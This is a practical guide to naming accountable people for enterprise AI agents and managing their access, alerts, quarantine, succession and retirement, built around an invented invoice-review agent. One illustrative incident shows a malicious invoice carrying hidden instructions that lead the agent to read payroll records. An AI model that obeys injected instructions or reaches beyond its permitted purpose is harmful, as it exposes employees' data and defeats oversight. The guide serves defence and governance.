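Naming accountable people one agent at a time is slow for a company with hundreds of agents. Saviynt lets administrators write rules that assign them automatically. A rule runs when somebody registers an agent or changes its labels, and it can check the agent's platform, model, importance or labels. The invented company could write a rule that names the head of accounts payable as business owner and the platform engineer as technical owner of every agent labelled "accounts payable".

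Engineering teams can also register agents from their deployment pipeline, the software that tests and releases new versions. When the pipeline builds an agent, it sends Saviynt the agent's details, including the intended owner. This registers the agent before it reaches production, and nobody has to remember to fill in a form.

Okta's version is simpler. An administrator can set either two to five people or one group as the default owners for each platform from which Okta imports agents. According to Okta's *Configure imported AI agents*, these defaults are already filled in when an administrator opens an imported agent's settings, and the administrator can change them.

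Assigning a default person by platform works better for oversight owners than for sponsors. The engineer who runs a platform probably knows how its agents sign in and where their logs are. But those agents may work for finance, personnel and sales, and one person is unlikely to know whether all three departments still need them.

Labels can reflect an agent's purpose more closely if they are correct. The builder often chooses them. A builder who creates an invoice-review agent by copying the settings of an old travel-expense agent may copy its label too, and the rule will then assign the new agent to whoever runs travel. Somebody in finance should confirm the label before the company relies on the assignment.

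Saviynt says that one rule can close the gap in ownership by assigning owners to hundreds of existing agents in seconds. Nobody can learn what hundreds of agents do that quickly, so it would be safer to treat the rule as a nomination. Each person would get a list of the agents assigned to them and a deadline for accepting or refusing them. A newly registered agent would stay inactive until that person replied. The company could also use the lists to spot a rule that is too broad, such as one that assigns eighty agents to one person.

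### Passing the names to other systems

The invoice-review agent works with a payment system and a supplier database, and each may keep its own record of the agent. If these records do not name the accountable people, a payment system administrator who notices something strange has to look elsewhere for someone to call. SCIM, the protocol that already carries staff records between systems, could carry agents' records too.

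The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been discussing a common format for agent records. The IETF's *SCIM Agentic Schema Draft Consolidation Progress* (2026) describes work in March to merge two earlier proposals. One aim was to let companies see agents awaiting approval as well as active ones. In June, Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Okta and Nextident, published a format in *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (2026).

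In this format, the main part of the invoice-review agent's record might look like this before activation:

```json
{
  "agentUserName": "invoice-review-agent",
  "displayName": "Invoice review agent",
  "description": "Checks invoices and proposes payments",
  "active": false,
  "owners": [
    { "value": "user-1042", "displayName": "Head of accounts payable" },
    { "value": "user-2317", "displayName": "Platform engineer" }
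  ]
}
```

A record needs the agent's two names and the "active" field, which shows whether the agent is switched on. The "owners" list is optional, and Wahl and colleagues' sample record, for an agent that helps tour guides, has no owners. Entra will not create an agent identity without a sponsor, but another system could receive a valid record of the same agent with no person's name in it.

The format also has only one list for everyone responsible. The payment system would receive the names of the head of accounts payable and the engineer, but the list would not show which of them to call about a stolen key. Their job titles help here, but personal names alone would not. Wahl and colleagues allow extensions, so a company or vendor could add separate fields for the two roles. Kushwaha's extension adds an agent's state, its degree of autonomy and the dates between which it may operate, but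 keeps the single list.

Kushwaha's example is also an invoice-review agent. Its owner is listed as "Finance Platform Team", but the reference leads to the record of an individual user, who also activated the agent. This is only an illustration, but in a real record like it, a team's name could hide whether any particular person has agreed to answer for the agent, and the owner could have approved their own agent.

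An entry in the list can refer to a user, a group or another agent. Listing another agent makes sense for helpers. If the invoice-review agent starts a helper to convert currencies, the helper's record can name the invoice-review agent as its owner, which shows where the helper came from. Kushwaha advises against giving a helper more authority than the agent responsible for it, because an agent could otherwise gain power by creating a stronger one.

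An agent cannot be accountable, though, so somebody must be able to trace these references to a person. Wahl and colleagues do not require this, so two agents could name each other as owners. A company that adopts the format should reject any record whose chain of owners does not end with a person. It should also copy that person's name into the helper's registry entry so that nobody has to follow the chain during an emergency.

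It is too early to treat the format as a standard. In August 2026 it was still a first version by individual authors, and no IETF working group had adopted it. That version expires on 7 December 2026, because such drafts last at most six months unless their authors update them. People can still use the format after that, but a later version could change or drop the "owners" list. Kushwaha's extension depends on the same draft and expires on 27 January 2027. For now, a company should keep the full record of its accountable people in its own registry and use SCIM only to send copies.

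### Testing an assignment

Listing someone in a registry doesn't ensure that they can oversee the agent or have agreed to do so. Before the invoice-review agent handles real invoices, the company therefore checks that each accountable person still works there, has accepted the role, understands the agent's purpose, and has the authority and ability to stop it.

The company should check its personnel system to confirm that the person is active, since the agent registry may be out of date. SailPoint automatically removes inactive people from an agent's list of additional owners, but according to Simform, Entra does not automatically check whether a sponsor's account has been disabled. If the sponsor is a group, at least one active member must be accountable for the agent.

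The named person accepts by sending a dated reply about this agent and its current access. A name filled in by a default or a rule does not count as accepted until that person replies. A reply from an assistant does not count, nor does a general agreement to look after "finance automation".

The company can check in a short conversation whether each person understands the agent. The head of accounts payable should be able to explain what the agent does, who would do the work without it and what would make them switch it off, such as a single proposal to pay an unknown bank account. If their only answer is that IT runs it, the company needs to choose a different sponsor or explain the agent better. The engineer should be able to say where the logs are, how the agent signs in and which of its permissions could do the most damage.

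The company should test the power to stop the agent, because a permission can look right and still not work. If the sponsor is a dynamic group, Microsoft warns that a change to the group's rule or to a member's details can take up to 24 hours to take effect, so a new head of accounts payable might be unable to disable the agent on their first day. In Copilot Studio, only agents running in Teams use their Entra identity for the whole sign-in process, and agents elsewhere still reach their connectors by an older method. Disabling the identity may not stop an agent everywhere, so the company should run the test where people use the agent.

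The person also needs the authority to stop the agent. A clerk who is an agent's sponsor by default may be able to disable it in Entra but expect trouble from their manager for doing so. The company should put in writing that a sponsor may stop the agent without asking first and will not be blamed for a false alarm.

For the test, the engineer activates the invoice-review agent with only a test mailbox connected. The head of accounts payable disables it, the engineer sends a test invoice, and both check that no payment proposal appears. The engineer then re-enables the agent, confirms that it processes the invoice correctly, and connects the real mailbox.

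## Access, security and incidents: what the accountable people decide

Once the invoice-review agent is running, the people accountable for it have to decide which permissions it gets and for how long, who renews them, who replaces its credentials and who reads the alerts. If they don't make one of these decisions, a default in the company's software applies. Some defaults remove the agent's access, and others let it continue.

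The invented company uses Entra and divides the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Sponsor | Oversight owner | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which permissions to grant | Explains why the task needs the information | Finds the narrowest permission that provides it | The agent gets no new access |
| Whether to renew them | Requests an extension or lets them end | Reports which ones the agent has used | Permissions in an access package end, but direct grants continue |
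| Whether they pass a review | Approves or denies them | Explains them in plain language | Depends on a setting |
| When to replace credentials | Agrees to any interruption | Replaces them | The old ones work until they expire |
| How to respond to an alert | Judges whether the behaviour is expected | Finds the cause | The agent keeps running unless a policy blocks it |
| Whether to restart the agent | Confirms that the work is still needed | Fixes the fault and re-enables the agent | The agent stays off |

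### Granting access for a limited time

An administrator can grant a permission directly to an agent identity, but Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that such a grant lasts indefinitely and bypasses approval. An access package adds an approval process and an end date. Microsoft describes these steps:

1. An administrator creates the package and chooses its contents. These can be memberships of security groups, permissions to use an application's programming interface, and some administrator roles.
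2. The administrator sets the rules, including one to three stages of approval, the approvers, the end date and whether anyone can extend the access.
3. The sponsor or owner requests the package for the agent. The agent can also send a request itself, or an administrator can assign the package directly.
4. The approvers accept or refuse the request. If they accept, the agent gets the access until the end date.
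5. As that date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension or let the access end. An extension may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access.

The company gives its agent an access package that ends on 11 June, the date of the next review in the registry. The manager of the supplier database approves the package, because the sponsor and the engineer both want the agent to work. If the head of accounts payable misses the notice, the agent will lose its access and the clerks will have no payment proposals on 12 June. That is inconvenient, but it's better than the agent keeping its access without anyone deciding that it should.

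An administrator can set access granted through a package to end up to 3,660 days later, about ten years, or never to expire, according to Microsoft's *Create an access review of an access package in entitlement management*. Packages for agents cannot include SAP roles or SharePoint site roles, so a company whose payment system depends on SAP roles needs another way to approve and end that access.

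The approver should check who sent the request. Following Microsoft's instructions makes a package available to all agents in the company's directory, so a travel-expense agent could request the invoice package. An invoice-review agent that has read a malicious invoice might also request whatever access the attacker wants. The company therefore asks the sponsor to confirm the business reason for any request that comes from the agent itself.

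When a package ends, the agent loses only the access the package gave it, and keeps direct grants and permissions inherited from the blueprint. The access a package gives can also change without a new request. Suppose the package puts the agent in a "Finance records" group, which can read supplier data. If somebody later gives the group access to payroll, the agent gets that access too. The engineer therefore has to check both which groups the agent belongs to and what each group can access.

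Even a few weeks may be too long for an agent to hold powerful permissions. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) began previewing just-in-time access for agents, which gives an agent a permission when a task needs it and removes it soon afterwards. Chaudhary (2026) explains in *PIM for AI agents* that a company can, for example, require a valid ticket number and then approve the request automatically or send it to a person. A valid ticket number doesn't show that the work needs this particular access. Automatic approval is reasonable for reading one more supplier record, but a person should approve access to payroll.

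### Reviewing access the agent already has

In an access review, a named person periodically confirms or withdraws permissions. An administrator chooses the reviewers, how often reviews occur, from monthly to annually, and how many days each stays open. Microsoft emails the reviewers shortly after a review starts and again at its midpoint. Reviewers can change their decisions until the review closes, and the administrator can require them to give reasons.

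Microsoft wrote these instructions for users' access, so the company should test whether its agents appear in the review. Some of the reviewer options, such as having users or their managers review the users' access, make little sense for an agent. The company instead names the head of accounts payable as the reviewer, which fits Microsoft's description of sponsors as accountable for access reviews.

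Before the review, the engineer sends the sponsor a list of what each permission allows and when the agent last used it. In one review, the list shows that the agent has not read a delivery record for two months. The agent stopped because finance now checks deliveries in another system. The sponsor knows this and withdraws the permission, which the engineer might have kept in case the agent needed it again.

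If the reviewers do not respond, Entra can leave the access unchanged, remove it or follow an automatic recommendation. The recommendation is to approve if the account has signed in during the last 30 days and to deny if it hasn't. This is a poor test for an agent that runs every night, because the agent will always have signed in, even if it no longer needs all its permissions.

Removal is the better default for the invoice-review agent, because clerks can do its work by hand. If a sudden stop would cause serious harm, the company could send the unanswered review to the sponsor's manager a week before it closes.

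A denial may not take effect immediately. Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps* describes a setting that applies denials automatically when a review ends. If the setting is off, someone has to apply them by hand. Entra Diff's *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* reports that reviewers can now approve or deny a whole access package, and that a denial removes the package's contents on the review's end date. If a sponsor denies access on the second day of a 30-day review, the agent could therefore keep it for four more weeks. In an urgent case, an administrator should remove the package assignment, which ends the access at once.

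Software can more easily detect an agent that has stopped working altogether. Entra Diff describes a preview policy that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity and disables the agent after 90. If an agent has no owner, the policy might therefore disable it without warning anyone.

### What the oversight owner should be able to report

The engineer is accountable for the agent's security between reviews as well as during them. The Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to be able to tell from their logs which agents were active in a given period, what permissions they had, which agent and person were behind each action, and which policies allowed it. Each log entry should therefore record the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the decision and its reason, the policy version, and a number that links related events.

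The company uses these records for a one-page report that the engineer can produce at any time. It chose the measures itself.

| Item | How the engineer measures it |
|---|---|
| Access | List direct, packaged and inherited permissions, and count those the agent has not used for 90 days |
| Time limits | Count the permissions that have no end date |
| Credentials | List every credential and where it is stored, with its age and expiry date |
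| Configuration | Compare the current model, instructions and tools with those that passed the security review |
| Helpers | List the agents to which this one can delegate, and find last month's longest delegation chain |
| Logging | Pick ten payment proposals at random and count how many the logs connect to an invoice, the agent and a clerk |
| Alerts | Count open alerts and measure how long each waited before a person read it |
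| Known weaknesses | Count unfixed security findings and note the age of the most serious one |
| Ability to stop | Measure the minutes between the order to stop and the agent's last action in the latest test |

The coalition describes an automated routine for replacing credentials. On a schedule or when a policy triggers it, software issues a new credential, puts it into use and revokes the old one after a short grace period. The log should show the reason for the change and who authorised it. After a theft, the engineer should revoke the old credential immediately, even though the agent may stop. The list of credentials to replace has to be complete, because Cloudflare's intruder used the few that staff had missed among thousands.

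The engineer has fewer credentials to replace for some agents. Microsoft (2026) has introduced connections without stored secrets between some outside platforms and Agent 365, its product for managing agents. For such a connection, the engineer reports that no secret is stored and checks who can change the connection.

A single risk score cannot replace this report. Microsoft bases each agent's risk level in Entra on behaviour such as unusual sign-ins and attempts to reach unfamiliar resources. An agent with far too much access could therefore have a low risk level because it has never used most of that access. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) describes a newer feature that is aimed at this problem and could help the engineer fill in the first row.

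### From an alert to a decision

Microsoft Entra learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a sudden rise in sign-ins, access to unfamiliar resources or failed attempts to reach forbidden ones. In May 2026, Entra ran all these checks offline rather than in real time, so an alert could arrive well after the event. In November, Microsoft released a preview of a continuously updated view of agent risk.

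Interpreting an alert usually takes someone who knows the business. If the invoice-review agent signs in three times as often as usual, an attacker may have stolen a token, or it may be the end of the quarter, when suppliers send most of their invoices. Microsoft asks the sponsor to determine whether behaviour is expected and to authorise suspending the agent or removing its permissions, while the owner handles credentials and restarts. The engineer should still check the sponsor's explanation against the evidence. If the head of accounts payable attributes the extra sign-ins to the end of the quarter, the number of invoices should have risen too.

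The sponsor may never see the alert, because Microsoft restricts the report on risky agents to certain administrators. The report includes the sponsor's name, so the company tells its security analyst to read it every morning and call both the sponsor and the engineer about anything new.

The analyst also needs to know how "Confirm compromise" and "Disable" differ. "Confirm compromise" sets the agent's risk to high, which blocks the agent only if the company has a policy that blocks high-risk agents. Microsoft warns that without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep accessing resources indefinitely after Entra has flagged it. "Disable" prevents all the agent's sign-ins.

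As alternatives to stopping the agent, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests narrowing its credentials, reducing the permissions it borrows from users, or requiring human approval for every payment. These suit a case where the agent proposes odd payments but there is no sign that anyone has taken control of it. If there is such a sign, the analyst should disable the agent without waiting for the sponsor.

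If the analyst can't tell which agent is responsible, the company may have to stop all its agents. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes separate policies that block agent identities, block agents' user accounts and prevent people from signing in to agents. A company that uses only one of these may leave another route open. Microsoft recommends running the policies in report-only mode before enforcing them. It makes sense to do this well before an emergency, because a general block can stop agents that other departments depend on.

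### Five states for an agent's record

An inactive agent may be new, paused, under investigation or retired, and anyone who wants to restart it needs to know which. Kushwaha's SCIM Agent Governance draft, from July 2026, would record an agent's status as one of five states. The draft is one Oracle employee's proposal, not an agreed standard. Four of the states come from ISO/IEC 24760-1, an international standard for managing identities, and Kushwaha added the fifth, quarantine.

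| State | Meaning | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Established | The agent has a record but cannot sign in yet | Active, archived |
| Active | The agent is fully operational | Suspended, quarantined, archived |
| Suspended | An administrator has paused the agent | Active, quarantined, archived |
| Quarantined | The agent is frozen during a security investigation | Suspended, archived, or active if local policy allows |
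| Archived | The agent has permanently lost its authority | None |

Systems that follow the draft must reject any other change of state. They must also record when each change happened and who or what made it, and they can store a reason, such as "securityInvestigation".

Suspension and quarantine both stop the agent, but they serve different purposes. The company might suspend the invoice-review agent for a week while replacing its payment system. The draft says systems should revoke or suspend a suspended agent's tokens, but leaves the details to each organisation. Kushwaha argues that this is too loose for a compromised agent, which can do a lot of damage before an administrator responds. In quarantine, systems must therefore block all access immediately and revoke every token.

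Quarantine also protects evidence. Investigators need to see the agent's owners, credential references and helpers as they were when somebody noticed the problem, so nobody may edit the record except through the authorised review. An engineer who corrected the agent's details straight away could destroy the best clue to what happened. After the investigation, the agent normally moves to suspended, where the engineer can make repairs while it is still off. Returning it directly to active requires explicit approval from an authorised administrator.

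The draft does not specify whether a sponsor or an oversight owner should make each change. At the invented company, either the sponsor or the oversight owner can suspend the agent, the engineer or the security analyst can quarantine it, and only the head of security can end a quarantine.

A change in the record may also reach other systems too slowly. SCIM systems typically check for updates at intervals, so the payment system might accept requests from a quarantined agent until it next checks. Kushwaha recommends a separate real-time signal for quarantine. An agent's record can also still show "active" after its permitted period has ended. Systems should treat such an agent as suspended, and Kushwaha gives a search that reviewers can use to find these agents.

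### An illustration: payroll queries at night

This incident is invented. The company has added Kushwaha's five states to its own registry and is still testing its policy for blocking high-risk agents, so nothing blocks the agent automatically.

At 02:10 on a Tuesday in May, the invoice-review agent starts querying payroll records, which it has never done before. Entra flags access to an unfamiliar resource. The alert appears at 06:30. The analyst reads it at 07:00 and calls the head of accounts payable and the engineer.

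The company pays a few contractors through payroll, so the sponsor considers whether somebody might have wanted the agent to look for people who are paid twice. But nobody has asked for that, and the purpose in the registry covers only suppliers' invoices and bank details. The sponsor says that the behaviour is not expected and disables the agent at 07:10. The clerks start checking invoices by hand.

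The engineer changes the registry entry from suspended to quarantined. Disabling the agent stops it from getting new tokens, but a token it already holds may keep working for a while, so the engineer checks the payroll system's own logs to confirm that the queries have stopped. Entra doesn't enforce the company's quarantine, so the engineer also agrees not to change the agent's settings until the analyst has copied them.

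By the afternoon they have found two causes. A week earlier, a payroll administrator gave the "Finance records" group, which includes the agent, access to payroll for a new reporting tool. At 02:05 on Tuesday, an invoice arrived with hidden instructions for the agent to look up employees' bank details. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text the agent reads to misuse the agent's existing privileges. The logs show that the agent read 340 payroll records but sent none of them outside the company. The privacy team decides whether the company has to tell the employees.

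The head of security closes the investigation on Wednesday, and the agent's state returns to suspended. The engineer removes the agent from the group, requests a package that covers supplier records only, replaces its credentials and adds a filter for hidden text. When the engineer sends the malicious invoice again, the agent ignores the instruction. The filter may miss a cleverer instruction, but the agent can no longer reach payroll. The sponsor confirms that finance still wants the agent, and on Thursday the engineer re-enables it.

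The analyst then closes the alert with "Dismiss risk". "Confirm safe" would have led Entra to avoid flagging similar activity, which the company still wants flagged. The engineer has to explain to the head of security why nobody noticed the group's new access for a week, and starts checking the group's permissions every Monday.

If the agent had only a sponsor, the head of accounts payable would still recognise the problem and disable the agent within minutes, but nobody would be accountable for finding the cause. An administrator might replace the credentials and re-enable the agent without noticing the group membership, and the next malicious invoice would succeed too.

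If the agent had only an oversight owner, the engineer would see a working agent using permissions it had been granted. A cautious engineer would disable it and start calling people in finance. A busier one might guess that finance had begun a new check on contractors and choose "Confirm safe", which could also hide the next night's queries.

If the agent had neither a sponsor nor an owner, as Okta allows, the analyst who received the alert would have nobody to call. The analyst could disable the agent if the company's rules allowed it, but would not know which department relied on the agent's work that morning. If the rules required an owner's consent, nobody could give it, and the agent could query payroll again on Wednesday night.

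## When a sponsor or owner leaves, and when an agent is retired

An assignment that two people accept can be out of date a year later. The head of accounts payable may resign, the platform engineer may move to another team, or a merger may put invoices under a different department. The agent may also no longer be needed, for example if finance buys software that does the same checks. None of these events changes the agent's credentials, so it keeps working. Microsoft warns that dormant agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended.

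An orphaned agent is one that can still act but has no current, active person accountable for it. To prevent this, a company needs a rule for who takes over when a sponsor or owner leaves, and a procedure for shutting down agents that nobody needs any more.

### How Entra replaces a departing sponsor

Entra can replace a sponsor through a lifecycle workflow, a series of tasks that runs when an employee's record changes. Microsoft provides one template for sponsors who leave and another for sponsors who change roles. When a sponsor leaves, the standard version works like this:

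1. The personnel department records the employee's last day, and the date reaches their Entra account.
2. The workflow starts on that date.
3. Entra emails the employee's manager about the change of sponsor.
4. Entra emails any co-sponsors of the same agents.
5. Entra looks up the manager, finds every agent identity the employee sponsors, adds the manager as a sponsor and removes the employee.

For a change of role, the workflow starts when a chosen detail in the employee's record changes, or when the employee joins or leaves a particular group.

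The transfer works only if the employee's record names a manager, according to Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*. Simform found no documented fallback for a blank manager field. The field is probably blank for the chief executive and for many guest users, such as an outside supplier's engineer who sponsors an agent.

Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether sponsorship passes to the manager when a sponsor leaves and nobody has set up a workflow. Its overview of agent governance describes the transfer as automatic. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* agrees, but warns that the manager is not notified without a workflow. Simform concludes from the documentation for the transfer task that sponsorship moves only if an administrator has added that task. A company can check its own system by making a test user who has a manager the sponsor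 of a harmless agent, then removing the user without running a workflow. The test should cover both disabling and deleting the account, because the overview does not define which counts as leaving.

The workflow also requires an Agent 365 licence. Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026) shows that Microsoft made this the single requirement in August 2026, replacing several cheaper licence combinations. Agent 365 comes with Microsoft's E7 subscription, and customers with certain smaller subscriptions can add it. Simform gives a list price of $15 per user per month, or $9,000 a month for 600 users.

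A company with only an ordinary Microsoft cloud subscription can still keep its agents' sponsors current by hand. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 27 July 2026* (2026) lists the agent registry, audit logs and the ability to reassign, block or delete agents among that subscription's features. For a company with twenty agents, an item on HR's checklist for departing employees may be enough.

### When the oversight owner leaves

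Microsoft's list of built-in tasks includes three for agent sponsors but none for technical owners. A group cannot be an owner, so a company cannot prepare for an owner's departure by giving ownership to the whole platform team. Microsoft suggests assigning several individual owners as backup. A company could also write its own extension to the leaver workflow that looks for agents the employee owns and alerts the head of the platform team.

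An owner who changes jobs inside the company may be a bigger security problem than one who leaves, because their account stays active and they keep all their rights over the agent and its blueprint. The company should remove the old owner as soon as the new one accepts the role.

The new owner should also replace any password or key that the old owner could have copied, because disabling a person's account does not cancel the agent's credentials. This replacement is unnecessary for a managed identity.

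### Named successors in SailPoint and Okta

SailPoint lets a company choose the successor in advance. If the primary owner's account becomes inactive or someone deletes it, ownership passes to the first active person on the list of additional owners. If the list is empty, SailPoint gives the agent to the primary owner's manager. If there is no manager, the agent has no primary owner until somebody adds one.

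This is better than going straight to the manager, because the company can choose someone who knows the agent. But SailPoint's rule depends on the account's status, so an owner who moves from finance to marketing remains the owner. Microsoft's template for changes of role covers that case.

Okta instead advises naming at least two owners. If one leaves, the other is already accountable and no transfer is needed. But Okta's instructions for adding agents do not describe a successor, so the company has to notice when only one owner remains and name another before that person leaves too.

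| Role | What starts the succession | Who takes over | If nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra sponsor, with a workflow | A leave date, or a change in the employee's details or groups | The sponsor's manager | No documented fallback |
| Entra owner | No built-in task | Any remaining owner | An administrator has to step in |
| SailPoint primary owner | An inactive or deleted account | The first active additional owner, then the manager | The agent has no primary owner |
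| Okta owner | Nothing in the registration instructions | Any remaining owner | Somebody has to add an owner |

### Is the manager a good successor?

A manager usually has the authority to stop an agent their own team uses and is easy to find in an emergency, but may know nothing about the agent. Microsoft's sample email tells the manager that they have taken over the employee's sponsorships but does not list the agents or explain what they do. A finance director who receives twelve agents this way might leave them all running because stopping one could break something.

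When an employee changes roles, responsibility for an agent can also pass to the wrong manager, because Entra looks up the manager when the workflow runs. If the personnel department has already entered the employee's new manager by then, the head of marketing could become responsible for a finance agent. The company should test the order of these updates before relying on the workflow.

For these reasons, it's better to treat the manager as a temporary sponsor. The registry can show the agent as "awaiting acceptance" until the manager accepts the role or finds someone more suitable. The same conditions apply as at registration.

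A deadline makes the request harder to ignore. The company gives a new sponsor ten working days to respond and suspends the agent if they don't. If stopping the agent could do serious harm, for example because it controls a warehouse's freezers, the request should go to a more senior manager instead, as with an unanswered access review.

Microsoft has been working to automate these rules. In March 2026, Microsoft staff described rules for Agent 365 that could detect a missing owner and then notify someone, flag the agent, disable it or delete it. In May, Microsoft staff said that customers could require sponsors or owners to verify their agents periodically, but that this was still manual. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* lists a preview of policies with periodic reconfirmation, a minimum number of sponsors, grace periods and enforcement. Deleting an agent because it lacks a sponsor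 or owner is too drastic, since the agent may still be useful and a suspension is easy to reverse.

Periodic reconfirmation can also catch changes that never reach the personnel system, such as when a sponsor keeps the same job title but no longer deals with invoices. But someone who gets thirty requests on the same morning may confirm them all without reading them. A request prompted by a specific event, such as a departure, is more likely to get a considered answer.

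A company could also attach the sponsor role to a job instead of a person. A dynamic group could contain whoever has the job title "head of accounts payable", so a new head would become the sponsor without anyone editing the agent. But the group would be empty while the job was vacant, and the new head might not know they are the sponsor. The company would still need to appoint a temporary sponsor during the vacancy and have the new head explicitly accept the role.

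### The invoice-review agent's sponsor resigns

Suppose the head of accounts payable resigns and their last day is 30 September. The standard workflow would notify their manager, the finance director, on that day, which leaves no time for a handover. Microsoft also has a template for tasks before an employee leaves, with an adjustable start date. Their employer has added the sponsorship email to that workflow and set it to run 14 days before the last day.

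On 16 September, the finance director gets an email that lists the invoice-review agent by name, because the company's personnel team adds the list from the registry. The director does not know how the agent works and nominates the deputy head, who will run the team until the company hires a replacement.

The departing head spends an hour taking the deputy through the agent's error rate, the payroll incident in May and the kinds of invoice it still handles badly. In a short test, the deputy disables the agent and the engineer re-enables it. The deputy accepts the role on 24 September, and the engineer then adds the deputy as a sponsor in Entra.

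On 30 September, the main workflow adds the finance director as a sponsor, removes the departing head and notifies the deputy. The agent now has two sponsors, because the transfer task adds the manager even when the agent already has another sponsor. The deputy removes the director, and the registry then lists only the deputy. The company also makes the deputy the reviewer for the agent's next access review, since changing a sponsor in Entra may not change a reviewer an administrator chose by name.

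If the company had no workflow and Simform's reading is right, Entra would still list the former head as sponsor on 1 October. The agent would keep proposing payments. If it queried payroll again, the security analyst would call someone who no longer worked there. The agent's access package would eventually expire, but its direct permissions would not.

### Finding orphaned agents

The simplest search, for agents with an empty sponsor or owner field, would miss the invoice-review agent in the case above because the field would still contain a former employee's name. The search also has to check whether each named person's account is active.

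Rencore's *Agent Identity*, which documents a product for governing Microsoft 365, describes such a check. By default, the product scans agent identities every day. It counts each agent's sponsors and owners and how many of them have disabled accounts. It rates a missing sponsor or owner as high severity and a disabled one as medium.

The medium rating makes sense when an agent has another active sponsor, but an agent whose only sponsor's account is disabled is as badly off as one with no sponsor listed and should get the same urgent treatment. A company can find these agents by subtracting the number of disabled sponsors from the total number of sponsors and checking for a result of zero. It should do the same for owners.

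A group has no user account to disable, so the company has to check the accounts of its members instead.

Checking accounts will not identify a sponsor who still works at the company but no longer deals with the agent. The company can compare each sponsor's current department with the one in the registry and ask for a new acceptance if they differ. It can also look for sponsors who have not answered their last two review requests.

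Administrators can now name fallback recipients for the warnings from Microsoft's inactivity policy, so someone can be notified about an idle agent that has no owner. The policy cannot detect an orphaned agent that still runs every night.

When the company finds an orphaned agent, it should first look for someone who can judge whether the agent's work still matters, for example by asking the team that receives the output. If nobody accepts responsibility for the agent by the deadline, the company suspends it. Complaints about the suspension may then help the company find a suitable sponsor.

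### Retiring an agent

Suppose that in January the company installs a new payment system that checks suppliers' bank details itself. The deputy, who now has the job permanently, decides to retire the invoice-review agent. The company uses this sequence:

1. **Decide.** The sponsor records the reason and the end date, and asks other teams whether they use the agent's output.
2. **Disable.** The engineer disables the agent identity, which stops it from getting new tokens, and checks the payment system's logs until its existing tokens have stopped working.
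3. **Stop connected software.** The engineer disables the agent's helpers, cancels its scheduled jobs and removes it from any delegation chains.
4. **Revoke access.** The engineer removes its access packages, direct permissions and group memberships, and cancels its credentials and any keys to outside services.
5. **Save the records.** The security analyst copies the logs and closes the registry entry without deleting it.
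6. **Delete.** After a waiting period that includes the end of a month, the engineer deletes the identity.

Disabling the agent isn't enough, because if someone re-enables it, even two years later, it regains access with whatever permissions it still has.

Cancelling a shared blueprint's credentials would also stop every other agent created from it. The invoice-review agent has its own blueprint, so the engineer can disable the blueprint too. Microsoft says this also prevents anyone from creating new agents from it.

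If an agent has a user account as well as an identity, it's easy to disable only one of them. Rencore calls an agent "half-decommissioned" if its user account is disabled but its identity is still enabled. The agent seems to be gone because it no longer appears in Teams, but it can still get tokens and use its application permissions.

Helpers are easy to miss for a similar reason. The helper that scores fraud risk may have its own identity and a nightly job, so it can keep reading invoices after the main agent stops. The engineer searches the registry for every agent that names the invoice-review agent as its owner. Scheduled jobs may be in other systems, so during the waiting period the engineer also looks for failed attempts to start the agent.

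The records should show who was accountable for the agent on any date. The company keeps the names of all the agent's sponsors and owners with their dates, the acceptances, the access reviews, and the logs of the agent's actions. Microsoft shows risk detections for at most 90 days, so the analyst has to export them within that time. AvePoint's *What Happens to an AI Agent After It's No Longer Needed?*, from a company that sells governance software, recommends archiving records under the organisation's retention policy. For the invoice-review agent, the company keeps these records as long as the payment records they help to explain.

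Microsoft now automatically cleans up related objects when someone deletes an agent, and it has added a recoverable form of deletion. The engineer uses the recoverable form first and checks that the agent's user account is gone too.

If nobody formally retires an agent, Microsoft's inactivity policy can delete it, but only after 455 days without use, a year after disabling it. Simform points out that each agent identity in Copilot Studio, used or not, counts towards the directory's limit, which is 50,000 objects by default, or 300,000 with a verified domain. A company that reaches its limit cannot create new agents there, and by default nobody is responsible for deleting abandoned drafts. The invented company makes each draft's sponsor responsible, and the sponsor must publish or delete the draft within 60 days.

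## What goes wrong when ownership is added after deployment

Many agents are already running before anyone thinks to appoint people to answer for them. Some are shadow agents, which the organisation has not registered or approved. A company that finds one can still appoint a sponsor and an oversight owner and record both in the registry, but it may not be able to find out what the agent did before then or whether it is safe to switch off.

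Suppose a clerk at the invented company had built the invoice-review agent in January, using an online tool to get through a backlog, and the company had never onboarded it. The clerk allowed the tool to read the invoice mailbox. The supplier database needed a password, so the clerk entered the one for "finance-reports", a service account that two reporting scripts already used. By spring the whole team relied on the agent, but the platform team did not learn of it until September.

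### How agents come to run without an owner

The clerk's route is common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security organisation, respondents said that shadow agents most often emerged in internal automation or scripts (51%) and on AI model platforms that offer custom assistants and plugins (47%). Developer-made workflows and online business software with built-in automation followed, at 40% each.

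Built-in automation is easy to overlook because the company doesn't have to build it. A supplier adds an agent to a product the company already pays for, an employee turns it on, and the platform team never receives a request.

Other agents start as approved experiments. A team tries one on last year's invoices, connects it to the live mailbox to see how it performs, and never disconnects it. No single event turns the test into a service, so nobody asks who should be accountable for it. Agents also end up without owners when staff leave or when a bulk import doesn't assign any.

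It can also be unclear which department is responsible for an agent. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that security had primary responsibility for agents' sign-in and access at 28% of organisations, development or engineering at 21% and IT at 19%, while 9% had no clear owner. In the same survey, only 18% of organisations held business or product owners responsible when an agent did something unintended, and 15% were unsure who was responsible (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026). Even an organisation that names a responsible department may have no sponsor for a particular agent.

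### Finding the agent and deciding what to do with it

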